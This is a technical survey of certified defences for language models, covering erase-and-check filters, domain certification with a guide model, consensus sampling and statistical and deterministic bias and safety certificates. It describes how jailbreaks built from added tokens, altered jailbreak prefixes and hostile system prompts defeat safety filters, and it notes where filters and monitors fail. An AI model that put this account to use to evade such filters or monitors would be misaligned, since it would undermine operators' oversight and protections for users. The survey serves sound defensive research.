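Some attacks get a model to comply with a harmful request by adding tokens to it, often meaningless ones. A filter that recognises the request on its own may miss it once the extra tokens are there. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, therefore run the filter on the prompt and on versions of it with up to d tokens erased. Their procedure, erase-and-check, flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. The proof takes two lines:

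- If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a request P, one of the erased versions is P itself.
- So if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags the altered prompt.

Erase-and-check therefore catches altered requests at least as often as the filter catches the originals. This holds for any choice of added tokens, so the operator can compute the guarantee without running any attacks. If the filter's verdicts are partly random, the same argument applies to the probability that a request is flagged.

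The number of checks depends on where the added tokens may be. If they all come at the end, d + 1 versions are enough. If they can be anywhere, the procedure has to try every set of up to d tokens, which for a prompt of n tokens means

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) checks.

For a prompt that arrives with 50 tokens, and d = 3, the counts are:

| Position of the added tokens | Checks |
|---|---|
| At the end | 4 |
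| In one block anywhere | 1 + 50 + 49 + 48 = 148 |
| Scattered anywhere | 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 |

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 3.3 × 10^13 ways to add three tokens at the end of a prompt, and four checks cover them all. But if the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, raising d from 3 to 6 increases the number of checks to 18.3 million.

The size of the protected model doesn't affect these numbers. Kumar and colleagues used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, as a filter. With this filter, 20,876 checks take about as much computation as 200 forward passes of a 7-billion-parameter model, or 20 passes of a 70-billion-parameter one. The four checks for an added ending take less than 4% of the computation of one pass of the 7-billion-parameter model.

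### Detection rates and false alarms

Kumar and colleagues also used Llama 2, a general language model, as a filter, instructing it to label each text "harmful" or "not harmful". It flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, which they trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful requests held back for testing. These are also the certified detection rates for every d. Without the erasing step, an attack that added 12 tokens got every harmful test prompt past DistilBERT.

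If a filter detects all 120 requests in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 97.5% of requests from the same source. Researchers have since developed more general certificates for the errors of such filters. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks that a language model judge misses. It assumes that prompts come independently from a fixed distribution, and it excludes attackers who adapt to the judge. The certificate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) must be recomputed whenever the monitored model, its sampling settings or the distribution of prompts changes. Erase-and-check could extend a certified detection rate to attackers who adapt, provided they only add tokens, and at most d of them.

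The operator also needs harmless prompts to pass. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, 97% of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, which was up to 20 times as fast. The table gives DistilBERT's results for the harder cases, measured on 120 harmless prompts using a single A100 graphics processor.

| Position of the added tokens | Most tokens erased | Harmless prompts passed | Time per prompt |
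|---|---|---|---|
| In one block anywhere | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 s |
| In one block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered anywhere | 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Scattered anywhere | 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

The harmless prompts in the dataset averaged only 14 tokens, so a 50-token prompt would take far longer in the last row.

Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless version of a prompt in a thousand, independently each time, four checks would raise a false alarm for 0.4% of harmless prompts, and 20,876 checks would do so for nearly all of them. DistilBERT avoided this because its training data included harmless prompts with tokens erased. Llama 2 had no such training, and its false alarms increased quickly when the added block could be anywhere in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 erased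 tokens for the Llama 2 filter.

A majority vote over the same erased versions would raise fewer false alarms, but it could certify only against added endings of at most d/2 tokens. Erase-and-check needs just one flag because its certificate covers only the verdict "harmful", so an attacker can still get a harmless prompt flagged. Kumar and colleagues think users have little reason to do this to their own prompts, but an outsider might plant text in a document to stop an assistant from processing it.

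Operators who don't need a certificate can save time by checking a random sample of the versions. Checking 30% of them caught more than 90% of attacks that appended up to 20 tokens, and took under 0.03 seconds per prompt.

### A guide model that never sees the prompt

Domain certification limits an assistant to one subject. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health service chatbot that should not help anyone commit tax fraud, however they phrase the request. The paper's method, VALID, uses a small guide model trained only on permitted text.

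The large model first writes an answer y to the prompt x. Let L(y|x) be the probability it gives to that answer, G(y) the probability that the guide gives to the same text without seeing the prompt, and N the number of tokens in the answer. The system returns y only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where the operator chooses k. Otherwise the large model tries again, up to T times in total, after which the system declines to answer.

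To derive the guarantee, fix a prompt x and an answer y. If y breaks the rule, the system never returns it. If y satisfies the rule, each attempt produces it with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T attempts, so

probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt. An attacker who makes the large model very likely to give a forbidden answer only causes the system to reject that answer.

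The threshold grows with the answer's length because the ratio L(y|x)/G(y) tends to grow with it. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the large model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to tokens of a permitted answer and 0.01 to tokens of a forbidden one. The ratio per token is then 2 for the permitted answer and 10 for the forbidden one. A ten-token permitted answer has a ratio of 2^10 = 1,024, and a one-token forbidden answer has a ratio of 10, so no fixed threshold could accept the first and reject the second. With k = 2, the rule allows a factor of 4 per token and classifies both correctly.

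For a single attempt, the probability of the forbidden answer is at most (4 × 0.01)^N, where N is the answer's length in tokens, 4 is 2^k, and 0.01 is the guide's typical token probability. This bound is about 10^−7 for five tokens and 10^−28 for 20, so short answers are harder to rule out. If the product of 2^k and the typical token probability were above 1, the bound would also be above 1 and guarantee nothing.

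Allowing more attempts makes the system more useful and weakens the guarantee only a little. In the experiments, allowing five attempts roughly halved the share of permitted answers that were refused when k was above 2. It makes the bound only five times as large. If 15% of answers fail the rule, a limit of five leads to an average of 1.18 attempts, though a prompt whose answers always fail uses all five.

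The bound covers one answer at a time, but an assistant can word off-topic help in a vast number of ways. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the bounds for all of them is intractable, so they report ε, the largest bound for any answer in a test collection of off-topic answers. For an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, they recommend an ε of about 10^−9. This is small enough for one particular answer, but keeping 1,000 answers to the same combined limit would require an ε 1,000 times smaller.

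### Medical questions

The largest experiment paired Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million parameters, about 2% of Llama's size. The guide was trained on roughly 200,000 medical question-and-answer pairs from the PubMedQA dataset and on Llama's answers to such questions, which took two hours on eight H100 processors. The off-topic answers came from SQuAD, a set of general reading questions, with its medical categories removed.

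With k set so that the system refused 10% of the medical answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had a bound below 10^−10. Any particular long answer is unlikely even without the system, so this figure makes the bound seem stricter than it is. It is fairer to compare the bound with the probability that Llama gives the same answer to an ordinary prompt, and the bound was typically about 10^24 times smaller.

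When Llama wrote the off-topic answers itself, the typical bound was even stricter, about 10^33 times smaller than the answer's ordinary probability, but there were more exceptions. At the same refusal rate, at least a tenth of those answers had a bound above their ordinary probability, which, with a single attempt, means the system accepted them.

Tightening the guarantee also lowers the score on medical benchmarks. A question counts as correct only if Llama chooses the right option and the system accepts the written reference answer. On PubMedQA, the score fell from 73.4% without the guide to 66.7% at ε = 10^−5 and 47.7% at ε = 10^−10. On medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, it was 37.1% even at ε = 1, which is no restriction, and 14.1% at ε = 10^−10. A looser threshold gave 65%. Emde and colleagues found that the guide rated many MMLU answers much like PubMedQA ones,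 but rated a long tail of them more like off-topic text, so the system rejected those. They expect training the guide on MMLU-style questions to help. A guide may therefore need examples of every style of answer the operator wants to allow.

### Rewording, refusals and open weights

The two systems differ most on reworded requests. Erase-and-check covers only text added to a request. If an attacker paraphrases the request, erasing words can't restore the original, so detection depends on whether the filter recognises the new wording. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some models respond to disguised harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can reliably distinguish from harmless ones. Domain certification covers every wording of the request, because its bound doesn't depend on the prompt.

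The guide judges text by its resemblance to the permitted subject, so it may accept dangerous medical advice that resembles good medical advice. Emde and colleagues doubt that their guide could distinguish a statement from its opposite. The guide also ignores the prompt, which causes other errors. In their example, a tax assistant may correctly answer "Once a year" to a question about tax returns, but the system might also accept that answer to "How often should I shower?" A filter trained on harmful requests checks for harm directly, but erase-and-check guarantees nothing about harmful requests that the filter misses in their original form, such as the 8% that Llama 2 missed.

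Domain certification also refused more often than erase-and-check. At ε = 10^−5 and with one attempt, it rejected 15% of the medical answers, while erase-and-check with DistilBERT blocked at most 2% of harmless prompts in the tests above. An operator could run both, since erase-and-check screens prompts and domain certification screens answers. Like any added filter, neither helps once users can run the model's weights themselves.

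### Blending two models, or requiring several to agree

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use a small model to stop a large one from copying protected books. Their safe model has 1.8 billion parameters and learned only from openly licensed text. It restrains Llama 3.1 70B while the answer is being written, so the system doesn't have to throw away finished answers. For each next token, the system combines the two models' probabilities in proportion to

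(safe model's probability)^w × (large model's probability)^(1 − w).

The method chooses the smallest weight w that keeps the combined distribution within a set distance of the safe model at each token. The distance is the average logarithm of the ratio of the combined probability to the safe model's probability. The distances allowed for all tokens add up to a budget K, which limits the same average for whole answers, whatever the prompt.

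The method made generation about 1.1 times slower. At a setting that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, web sources supported 53% of the claims in its generated biographies, compared with 9% of the claims in those from the safe model alone.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest, because a limit on an average allows rare large violations. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.01, and so gives the whole passage a probability of 10^−100. With natural logarithms and K = 20, the limit on the average allows the system to produce the passage up to 9% of the time. He et al. tested budgets of 0.1 to 20 per token for answers of up to 200 tokens, so their smallest K was 0.1 × 200 = 20. They also tested a version that limits the ratio for every answer, as domain certification does. With K = 20, this version would allow the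 passage a probability of at most e^20 × 10^−100, or about 5 × 10^−92. It had a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

These methods need a small model that the operator can trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that some of several models are safe, without knowing which. Suppose there are three models and at least two are safe. The system draws an answer from a random model and accepts it with probability

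(average of the two lowest probabilities) / (average of all three).

If the three models give an answer probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the system accepts the answer 75% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the system accepts it 0.1% of the time. After R failed rounds, the system declines to answer. The probability that it gives an unsafe answer is at most R times the average probability of an unsafe answer from the two safest models, for any definition of "unsafe".

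Safe models often word their answers so differently that the system would usually decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues also expect the method to help more against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking how often each model's answers are accepted and adjusting the models' weights.

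### The case for certifying a small component

A guarantee that depends only on the small component still holds after an upgrade of the large model. The bound in domain certification depends on the guide's probability, k and T, not on the large model. An operator who replaces Llama keeps the same bound for every answer, and only the share of refused answers changes.

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) tested such a replacement. A language model proposes engineering designs, and a separate program calculates whether they meet the requirements. The program approved no designs that failed the requirements, whether they came from Gemini or Llama 3.3 70B. It certified designs for 44 of 50 achievable goals with Gemini and 33 with Llama, so the weaker model made the system less useful without making its certificates less reliable.

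The same reasoning applies to AI agents that act through software tools. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) places a filter between the agent and its environment and bounds the probability of an irreversible action. The bound is statistical because it relies on logs of past behaviour. It holds for any language model behind the filter, as long as the environment, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same.

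But errors can enter wherever the small model connects to the rest of the system. *Sketchpad* (2026) certifies that a model with 0.8 billion parameters carries out arithmetic steps correctly for numbers of any length. The model reads only a small part of its working memory at a time, so checking 2,446 possible views is enough. The certificate does not cover translating a word problem into a calculation, so the final answer can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. The system gets about 7% of these translations wrong.

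## Statistical certificates of counterfactual bias

Sampling a large model's answers can support a statistical guarantee about how often the model itself behaves well, without a second model. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, LLMCert-B, which bounds the probability that a model answers without bias when prompts differ only in the demographic group they mention. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-4.

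### A specification for free-form answers

Garg and colleagues define counterfactual fairness by comparing a classifier's scores. LLMCert-B has to compare free-form answers instead, so Chaudhary and colleagues use a bias detector, a program that reads the answers to a set of counterfactual prompts together and returns 1 if it finds bias and 0 if it doesn't.

The specification combines a model L, a detector D and a distribution over sets of counterfactual prompts. The certificate bounds the quantity

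P(D(L(x₁), …, L(xₛ)) = 0),

which is the probability that the detector finds no bias when someone draws a random set x₁, …, xₛ and gives each prompt to the model separately.

A set might contain two requests to complete the same sentence about an engineer, one for a man and one for a woman. The distribution then puts the same random text in front of both requests, so they still differ only in gender.

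The definition excludes prompts where the group matters to the answer, such as a question about how to prepare for becoming a parent. Someone still has to decide which prompts to exclude, as with the asymmetric pairs of Garg and colleagues. Testing every remaining set of prompts is impossible because the shared part of a 2,000-token prompt can take about 10^10,000 forms.

### What 50 samples can prove

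The certifier draws n prompt sets independently and counts the unbiased results, k. It then uses the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard method from 1934, to compute a confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result. For 95% confidence, the lower limit is the probability at which k or more unbiased results would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer would.

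If all n results are unbiased, the lower limit p satisfies p^n = 0.025. For 50 samples this gives

p = 0.025^(1/50) = 0.929,

and the upper limit is 1. A single biased result reduces the lower limit to 0.894. However well a model behaves, 50 samples can't prove more than 0.93. Higher limits need more samples:

| Lower limit | Results needed, all unbiased |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 368 |
| 0.999 | 3,688 |
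| 0.9999 | 36,887 |

One biased result raises the requirement for 0.999 from about 3,700 samples to about 5,600.

As with voting, none of these numbers depends on the size of the model. With two groups, 50 samples require 100 answers. If each prompt and answer together have 300 tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters performs about 4.2 × 10^14 operations per certificate. Chaudhary and colleagues needed one to two minutes per certificate for reasonably fast models. At that speed, 3,688 samples would take about 75 to 150 minutes.

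### Nine models and three kinds of added text

Chaudhary and colleagues took 250 beginnings of sentences about professions from the BOLD dataset and prompted the model to complete each one for a man and for a woman. They also took 48 stereotypes from the DecodingTrust dataset and asked the model whether it agreed with each one about Black people and about white people.

Each certificate covers one set of prompts with one of three kinds of text placed before them, and is based on 50 samples. The first kind is a string of 100 random tokens. The second is a randomly altered version of a known jailbreak, which is a text written to make a model ignore its safety training. The third, used only for open models, is the jailbreak with small random changes to its embeddings, which users of a closed model can't change.

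The table gives results for six of the nine models. The middle columns show the share of unbiased results on BOLD in ordinary tests, and the last two show the average certificate bounds for altered jailbreaks.

| Model | BOLD, no added text | BOLD, original jailbreak | BOLD, altered jailbreaks | DecodingTrust, altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 0.22–0.42 | 0.85–0.99 |
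| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 0.44–0.67 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 0.60–0.83 | 0.73–0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.80–0.96 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |

These models are now outdated, but the results show why testing a distribution of prompts can reveal more than a fixed test. GPT-4 looked almost perfectly unbiased with the original jailbreak but gave biased answers noticeably more often with altered versions of that jailbreak. The choice of distribution matters just as much. With random tokens instead of jailbreaks, all nine models had average limits of at least 0.92 and 1.0 on BOLD.

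Chaudhary and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size. When they perturbed the jailbreak's embeddings, Vicuna with 13 billion parameters did better than Vicuna with 7 billion on BOLD (0.92–1.0 against 0.73–0.89) and worse on DecodingTrust (0.51–0.78 against 0.88–0.97). They suggest that the quality of safety training may matter more than size. The evidence is thin because they tested only two model families in two sizes.

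### Why accept a probability?

Chaudhary and colleagues ask how often a model gives biased answers. They reject a stricter specification that would require unbiased answers to every prompt, because attackers can always find a prompt that produces a biased one. Every model would fail that specification, so verifying it wouldn't help anyone choose between Mistral and GPT-4.

They also considered computing deterministic bounds on this probability, but that would take a lot of compute and require access to the model's weights. Ordinary benchmarks take little compute, but their results hold only for the prompts they contain, and a model may have seen those prompts in training. An attack proves that a bad prompt exists but doesn't measure how common such prompts are.

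These are good reasons to measure a probability, but Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications concern average behaviour. As with the random variants of the film review, such a guarantee gives little assurance against an attacker, who doesn't draw prompts at random.

### What the detector counts as bias

The certificate is based on the detector's outputs, so the detector's errors affect it. For BOLD, the detector uses a classifier that rates how favourably a text portrays someone. It reports bias if the ratings of the two completions differ by more than a threshold, or if one completion is derogatory enough on its own. Chaudhary and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 490 pairs, and the detector agreed with the majority in 76% of cases. When it reported bias, the workers agreed 93% of the time, but it found only 50% of the pairs that they considered biased.

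Bias that the detector misses can have a large effect on a certificate. If the detector finds no bias in 50 results, it would report bias in at most 7.1% of all prompt sets. But if it finds only half of all biased pairs, the true share could be 14.2%, which reduces the lower limit on the unbiased share from 0.93 to 0.86. Chaudhary and colleagues also expect that a perfect detector would lower the certified bounds, and they think some of the pairs that only the detector flagged really were biased.

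For DecodingTrust, the detector looks for phrases such as "I agree". It reports bias if the model agrees with the stereotype about at least one group but not about all of them. It therefore counts a model that always agrees as unbiased, but flags a model that agrees in a random 10% of its answers, regardless of group, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

The number of groups also affects how often the detector flags a model. A model that agreed at random with probability one half would be flagged half the time with two groups and three quarters of the time with three. When Chaudhary and colleagues added Asian people as a third group, Mistral's average limits with perturbed embeddings fell from 0.46–0.73 to 0.20–0.46. They attribute part of the drop to this property of the detector.

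Refusals count as unbiased responses, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible certificate, much as a classifier that labels every review "positive" is perfectly robust. Claude, Llama and, on DecodingTrust, GPT-4 often refused. Publishing the refusal rate beside each certificate would show when refusals may explain a good result.

Other differences in treatment can escape a detector that looks for insults or stereotypes. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested two models and found that neither refused any user, but GPT-4 hedged its answers more for younger men. Certificates for other kinds of harm also depend on a detector. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper bound on the risk of unsafe answers, as measured by a guardrail model.

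### Bias or general sensitivity?

A model may change its answer after any edit, so a difference between two counterfactual answers is weak evidence that the change of group caused it. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

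Yang and colleagues then reexamined a study that had reported that medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect, when chance alone would produce about six at a significance level of 5%. The same comparison did show a clear gender bias when models had to predict occupations from biographies.

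LLMCert-B has no comparison in which the group stays the same. An operator could add one by certifying a second distribution, in which each set contains two paraphrases about the same group. If both certificates gave similar limits, the first would be poor evidence of unequal treatment. This matters most for the DecodingTrust detector, which flags any disagreement between the answers, and less for detecting derogatory completions, which are a problem whatever their cause.

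### Averages of certificates

Each entry in the table above is an average over 250 or 48 certificates, and the average is not a certificate. At 95% confidence, about 12 of 250 intervals may miss the true probability, and nobody knows which ones.

The average also doesn't show how much results differ between prompt sets. Mistral's average interval on BOLD, 0.22–0.42, is 0.20 wide, while a single interval from 50 samples with the same midpoint would be about 0.27 wide. Intervals are narrower near 0 and 1, so Mistral must have been much more biased on some of the 250 sentences than on others. An operator who cares about a particular profession needs the certificate for that profession.

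An operator who cares about the average can estimate it more precisely by pooling the samples. The 250 sets contain 12,500 samples in total, enough to estimate Mistral's average probability to within about 0.012.

An average over kinds of bias can also hide a large bias of one kind. In tests of 11 newer models, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave Mistral one of the lowest overall bias scores, 0.078. Mistral's scores for gender and race were close to zero, but its score for religious appearance was 0.203.

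### Specifications as programs

Each new specification for LLMCert-B requires new sampling code, and a mistake in that code can invalidate the interval. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing these specifications. In a Lumos program, the user sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the type of interval, then describes how to draw one random prompt and which result to count.

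Lumos builds prompts from a graph whose nodes contain pieces of text and whose edges connect related pieces. For a conversation, each node might be a question, and a random path through the graph gives a sequence of related questions. The program for counterfactual bias draws a random prefix, attaches it to a sentence about a male engineer and to the same sentence about a female engineer, and passes both answers to the detector. It specifies 1,000 samples, which would give a lower limit of 0.996 if all were unbiased.

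Clopper-Pearson intervals are valid only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Lumos therefore requires that the tools a program calls keep no state between samples and don't change during the run. The samples would not be independent if a judge model could see its earlier verdicts, and their distribution could change if a provider updated the tested model partway through.

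Lumos adds almost nothing to the running time, 99% of which was spent waiting for the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct Lumos programs for all six specifications in the paper after the researchers refined their descriptions up to three times. The programs were about half as long as equivalent ones in Python.

The paper has no new bias certificates, but it certifies newer models for other properties. In one specification, Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images, gets a picture of a clear road and must answer whether a right turn is possible. With 200 samples, the probability of a correct answer was between 0.78 and 0.88 in clear weather and between 0.03 and 0.10 in heavy rain. A carmaker could not have used a certificate for clear weather to predict how the model would perform in rain.

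Another experiment measures how well models protect private email addresses. For each of 50 random prompts, Lumos calls BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, which computes deterministic bounds on the probability that the model's answer reveals no address. Lumos then averages the 50 lower bounds and the 50 upper bounds, and widens the resulting interval to allow for sampling error, which comes only from the choice of prompts.

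Over ten such specifications, BEAVER's bounds averaged 0.52–0.76 for Qwen-3 4B and 0.39–0.90 for Llama 3.2 3B. Sampling one answer per prompt gave 0.94–0.99 for both models. That interval must rest on more than 50 samples, since 50 can't give a lower limit above 0.93. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' default settings for choosing tokens, which restrict the answers that sampling produces, whereas BEAVER's bounds cover every possible answer. The settings are therefore part of the specification, and an operator who changes them needs a new certificate.

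The Lumos paper goes too far in calling statistical certification of this kind the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed systems. Domain certification bounds the probability of an answer for every prompt, though it requires a guide model. Developers have begun to use statistical certification. Amazon evaluated its Nova 2 models (2025) with a related framework for catastrophic risks in conversations, but its technical report gives no bounds from it and mentions only "strong performance".

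### Using the margin instead of counting

Counting biased and unbiased results ignores the margin, meaning how close each result was. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina et al., 2026) uses the margin for a different statistical guarantee, which covers random, harmless changes to a prompt, such as typing errors and altered formatting. The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and perform classification tasks in which the first token generated is the answer.

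A random change to the prompt shifts the margin by a random amount. If the average shift and its standard deviation are known, Chebyshev's inequality limits how often the margin can fall below zero. The model is guaranteed to give the right answer for at least 90% of the altered prompts if the margin on the original prompt exceeds the average drop by about 3.2 standard deviations. For example, if typing errors lower the margin by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold is 0.5 + 3.2 × 0.4 = 1.78, so a prompt with a margin of 2 gets a certificate.

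Zhou and colleagues found that the average shift is often far from zero, and they reduced it by subtracting a predicted shift from the model's scores. In the example, removing the whole average shift would lower the threshold to 1.28. Their correction raised the average share of test prompts that got a certificate from 8–32% to 14–64%, depending on the model and the type of change. It requires access to the model's weights, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts by 1% to 16% on average.

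The paper's main theorem uses the largest possible shift, c, instead of Chebyshev's inequality, and is weaker than it needs to be. For a failure rate of 10%, it requires a margin of at least 2.15c minus the average shift. The average shift can't exceed c, so the required margin is always at least 1.15c. But any margin above c already keeps the answer right under every shift the theorem allows.

Counting correct answers may also certify more prompts than the margin rule does. Zhou and colleagues generated 200 altered versions of each prompt. If the model answers at least 189 of 200 random versions correctly, a Clopper-Pearson interval gives 95% confidence that the success rate is above 90%, with no need to estimate the average shift or the standard deviation. In their tests, the models answered nearly all altered versions of certified prompts correctly, which suggests that the margin rule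 rejects many prompts that counting would certify.

The margin is more useful than counting when new prompts keep arriving, because counting needs fresh samples for each one. With the margin, under further assumptions about the data, an operator can measure the shifts once on a set of examples and then certify each new prompt with a single forward pass. These certificates guarantee correct answers and don't compare groups. But if both prompts in a counterfactual pair had a certificate allowing a 10% failure rate, the model would answer both correctly at least 80% of the time, even if the failures never overlapped.

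## Sound bounds on what a model may answer to one prompt

Statistical certificates are computed from counts of sampled answers, without using the probability of each answer. But anyone who can run a model with public weights can compute the exact probability of any answer. BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, adds up these probabilities to get deterministic bounds on how likely a model is to answer one prompt acceptably. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, they applied it to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

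### Adding up the answers

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a token, and a path is complete when the model produces an end marker. One forward pass gives the probability of every branch that leaves a partial answer, and the product along a path is the probability of reaching its end. An oracle, which is a program that judges answers, decides whether a complete answer has the required property. At any moment,

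lower limit = total probability of the answers judged acceptable,

upper limit = 1 − total probability of the answers judged unacceptable.

The gap between the limits is the probability of all the branches that the verifier has not yet resolved.

Suppose a model answers requests with computer commands and has a vocabulary of four tokens: "ls" (list files), "cat" (print a file), "rm" (delete a file) and the end marker. An answer is acceptable if it doesn't contain "rm". Later tokens can't remove an "rm", so the verifier can reject a whole branch as soon as that token appears. Each row of the table is one forward pass.

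| Partial answer | Ends there | "rm" comes next | Unresolved branches | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.05 | 0.10 | "ls" 0.60, "cat" 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| "ls" | 0.48 | 0.06 | "cat" 0.25, "ls cat" 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| "cat" | 0.15 | 0.05 | "ls cat" 0.06, "cat ls" 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| "ls cat" | 0.03 | 0.03 | "cat ls" 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The limits are valid after every row, so the operator can stop at any time.

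Real vocabularies are too large to follow every token. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step and counts the probability of the rest as unresolved, so its bounds still hold for the full model. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced an earlier verifier that also follows only the most probable tokens, but its results apply to a version of the model restricted to those tokens.

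### The most probable branch first

BEAVER uses branch and bound over answers instead of neurons, always expanding the most probable unresolved branch, as in the table. It stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the example would stop after three forward passes, because the remaining branches have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05. The tolerance applies to each branch separately, so the gap between the limits can exceed the tolerance. The gap is 0.11 in this example, and 0.33 in a larger example by Wadhwa and colleagues with a tolerance of 0.08.

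Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes. Any method must expand every partial answer whose probability exceeds the tolerance. In the example, these are the empty answer, "ls" and "cat". A partial answer is never more probable than the shorter one it extends, so BEAVER expands all of these before any less probable ones and then stops.

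The number of forward passes is also bounded. The probabilities of partial answers of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of these answers can have a probability above a tolerance of ε. For answers of up to L tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than L/ε forward passes, regardless of the size of the model or its vocabulary. With 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, it needs fewer than 32,000 passes.

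The theorem doesn't guarantee the narrowest possible gap for a given amount of computation. Suppose one branch has a probability of 0.30 and splits into a hundred equal continuations, while another has a probability of 0.25 and always ends at the next token. Expanding the second branch narrows the gap by 0.25, while expanding the first doesn't narrow it at all. A verifier can't determine in advance which expansion will narrow the gap more, but it can use earlier results to guide its choice. In one test with 300 prompts, a rule that favours parts of the tree where violations have already appeared reached a verdict on 178 prompts, compared with 157 for BEAVER's rule, but used 30% more forward passes.

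### Three tests on five models

Each test used 300 prompts. Each prompt combined a request with a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) designed to overcome the model's safety training.

- In the privacy test, the request lists five people with their email addresses and then names a sixth person. An answer fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron.
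- In the code security test, the model continues a C or C++ program that stops just before an insecure line. An answer fails if it matches one of 64 patterns of insecure code.
- In the toxicity test, the model finishes a provocative sentence. An answer fails if Detoxify, a classifier, gives any opening part of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

The privacy test allowed answers of up to 16 tokens and up to 500 forward passes per prompt, with a tolerance of 0.01. The other tests allowed answers of up to 32 tokens and up to 2,500 forward passes per prompt, with a tolerance of 0.001.

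A prompt is "risky" if the upper limit is below 0.9, which proves that the model fails more than 10% of the time. It is "safe" if the lower limit is above 0.9, so the model may still fail up to 10% of the time. All other prompts are "open". The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

| Model | Privacy | Code security | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
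| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, 6% of the privacy prompts, 21% of the toxicity prompts and 46% of the code prompts remained open.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a simpler sound method that samples complete answers and adds the exact probability of each distinct answer once to the acceptable or unacceptable total. On toxicity, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code security, it did so only 1.2 times as often. On privacy, the verdicts were nearly identical, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

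The large difference on toxicity probably depends on how early the oracle can reject an answer. BEAVER can reject every continuation at once after a single offensive word, while the sampling method subtracts only the probability of the answer it drew. A sampler that also rejected every continuation might come much closer to BEAVER's bounds.

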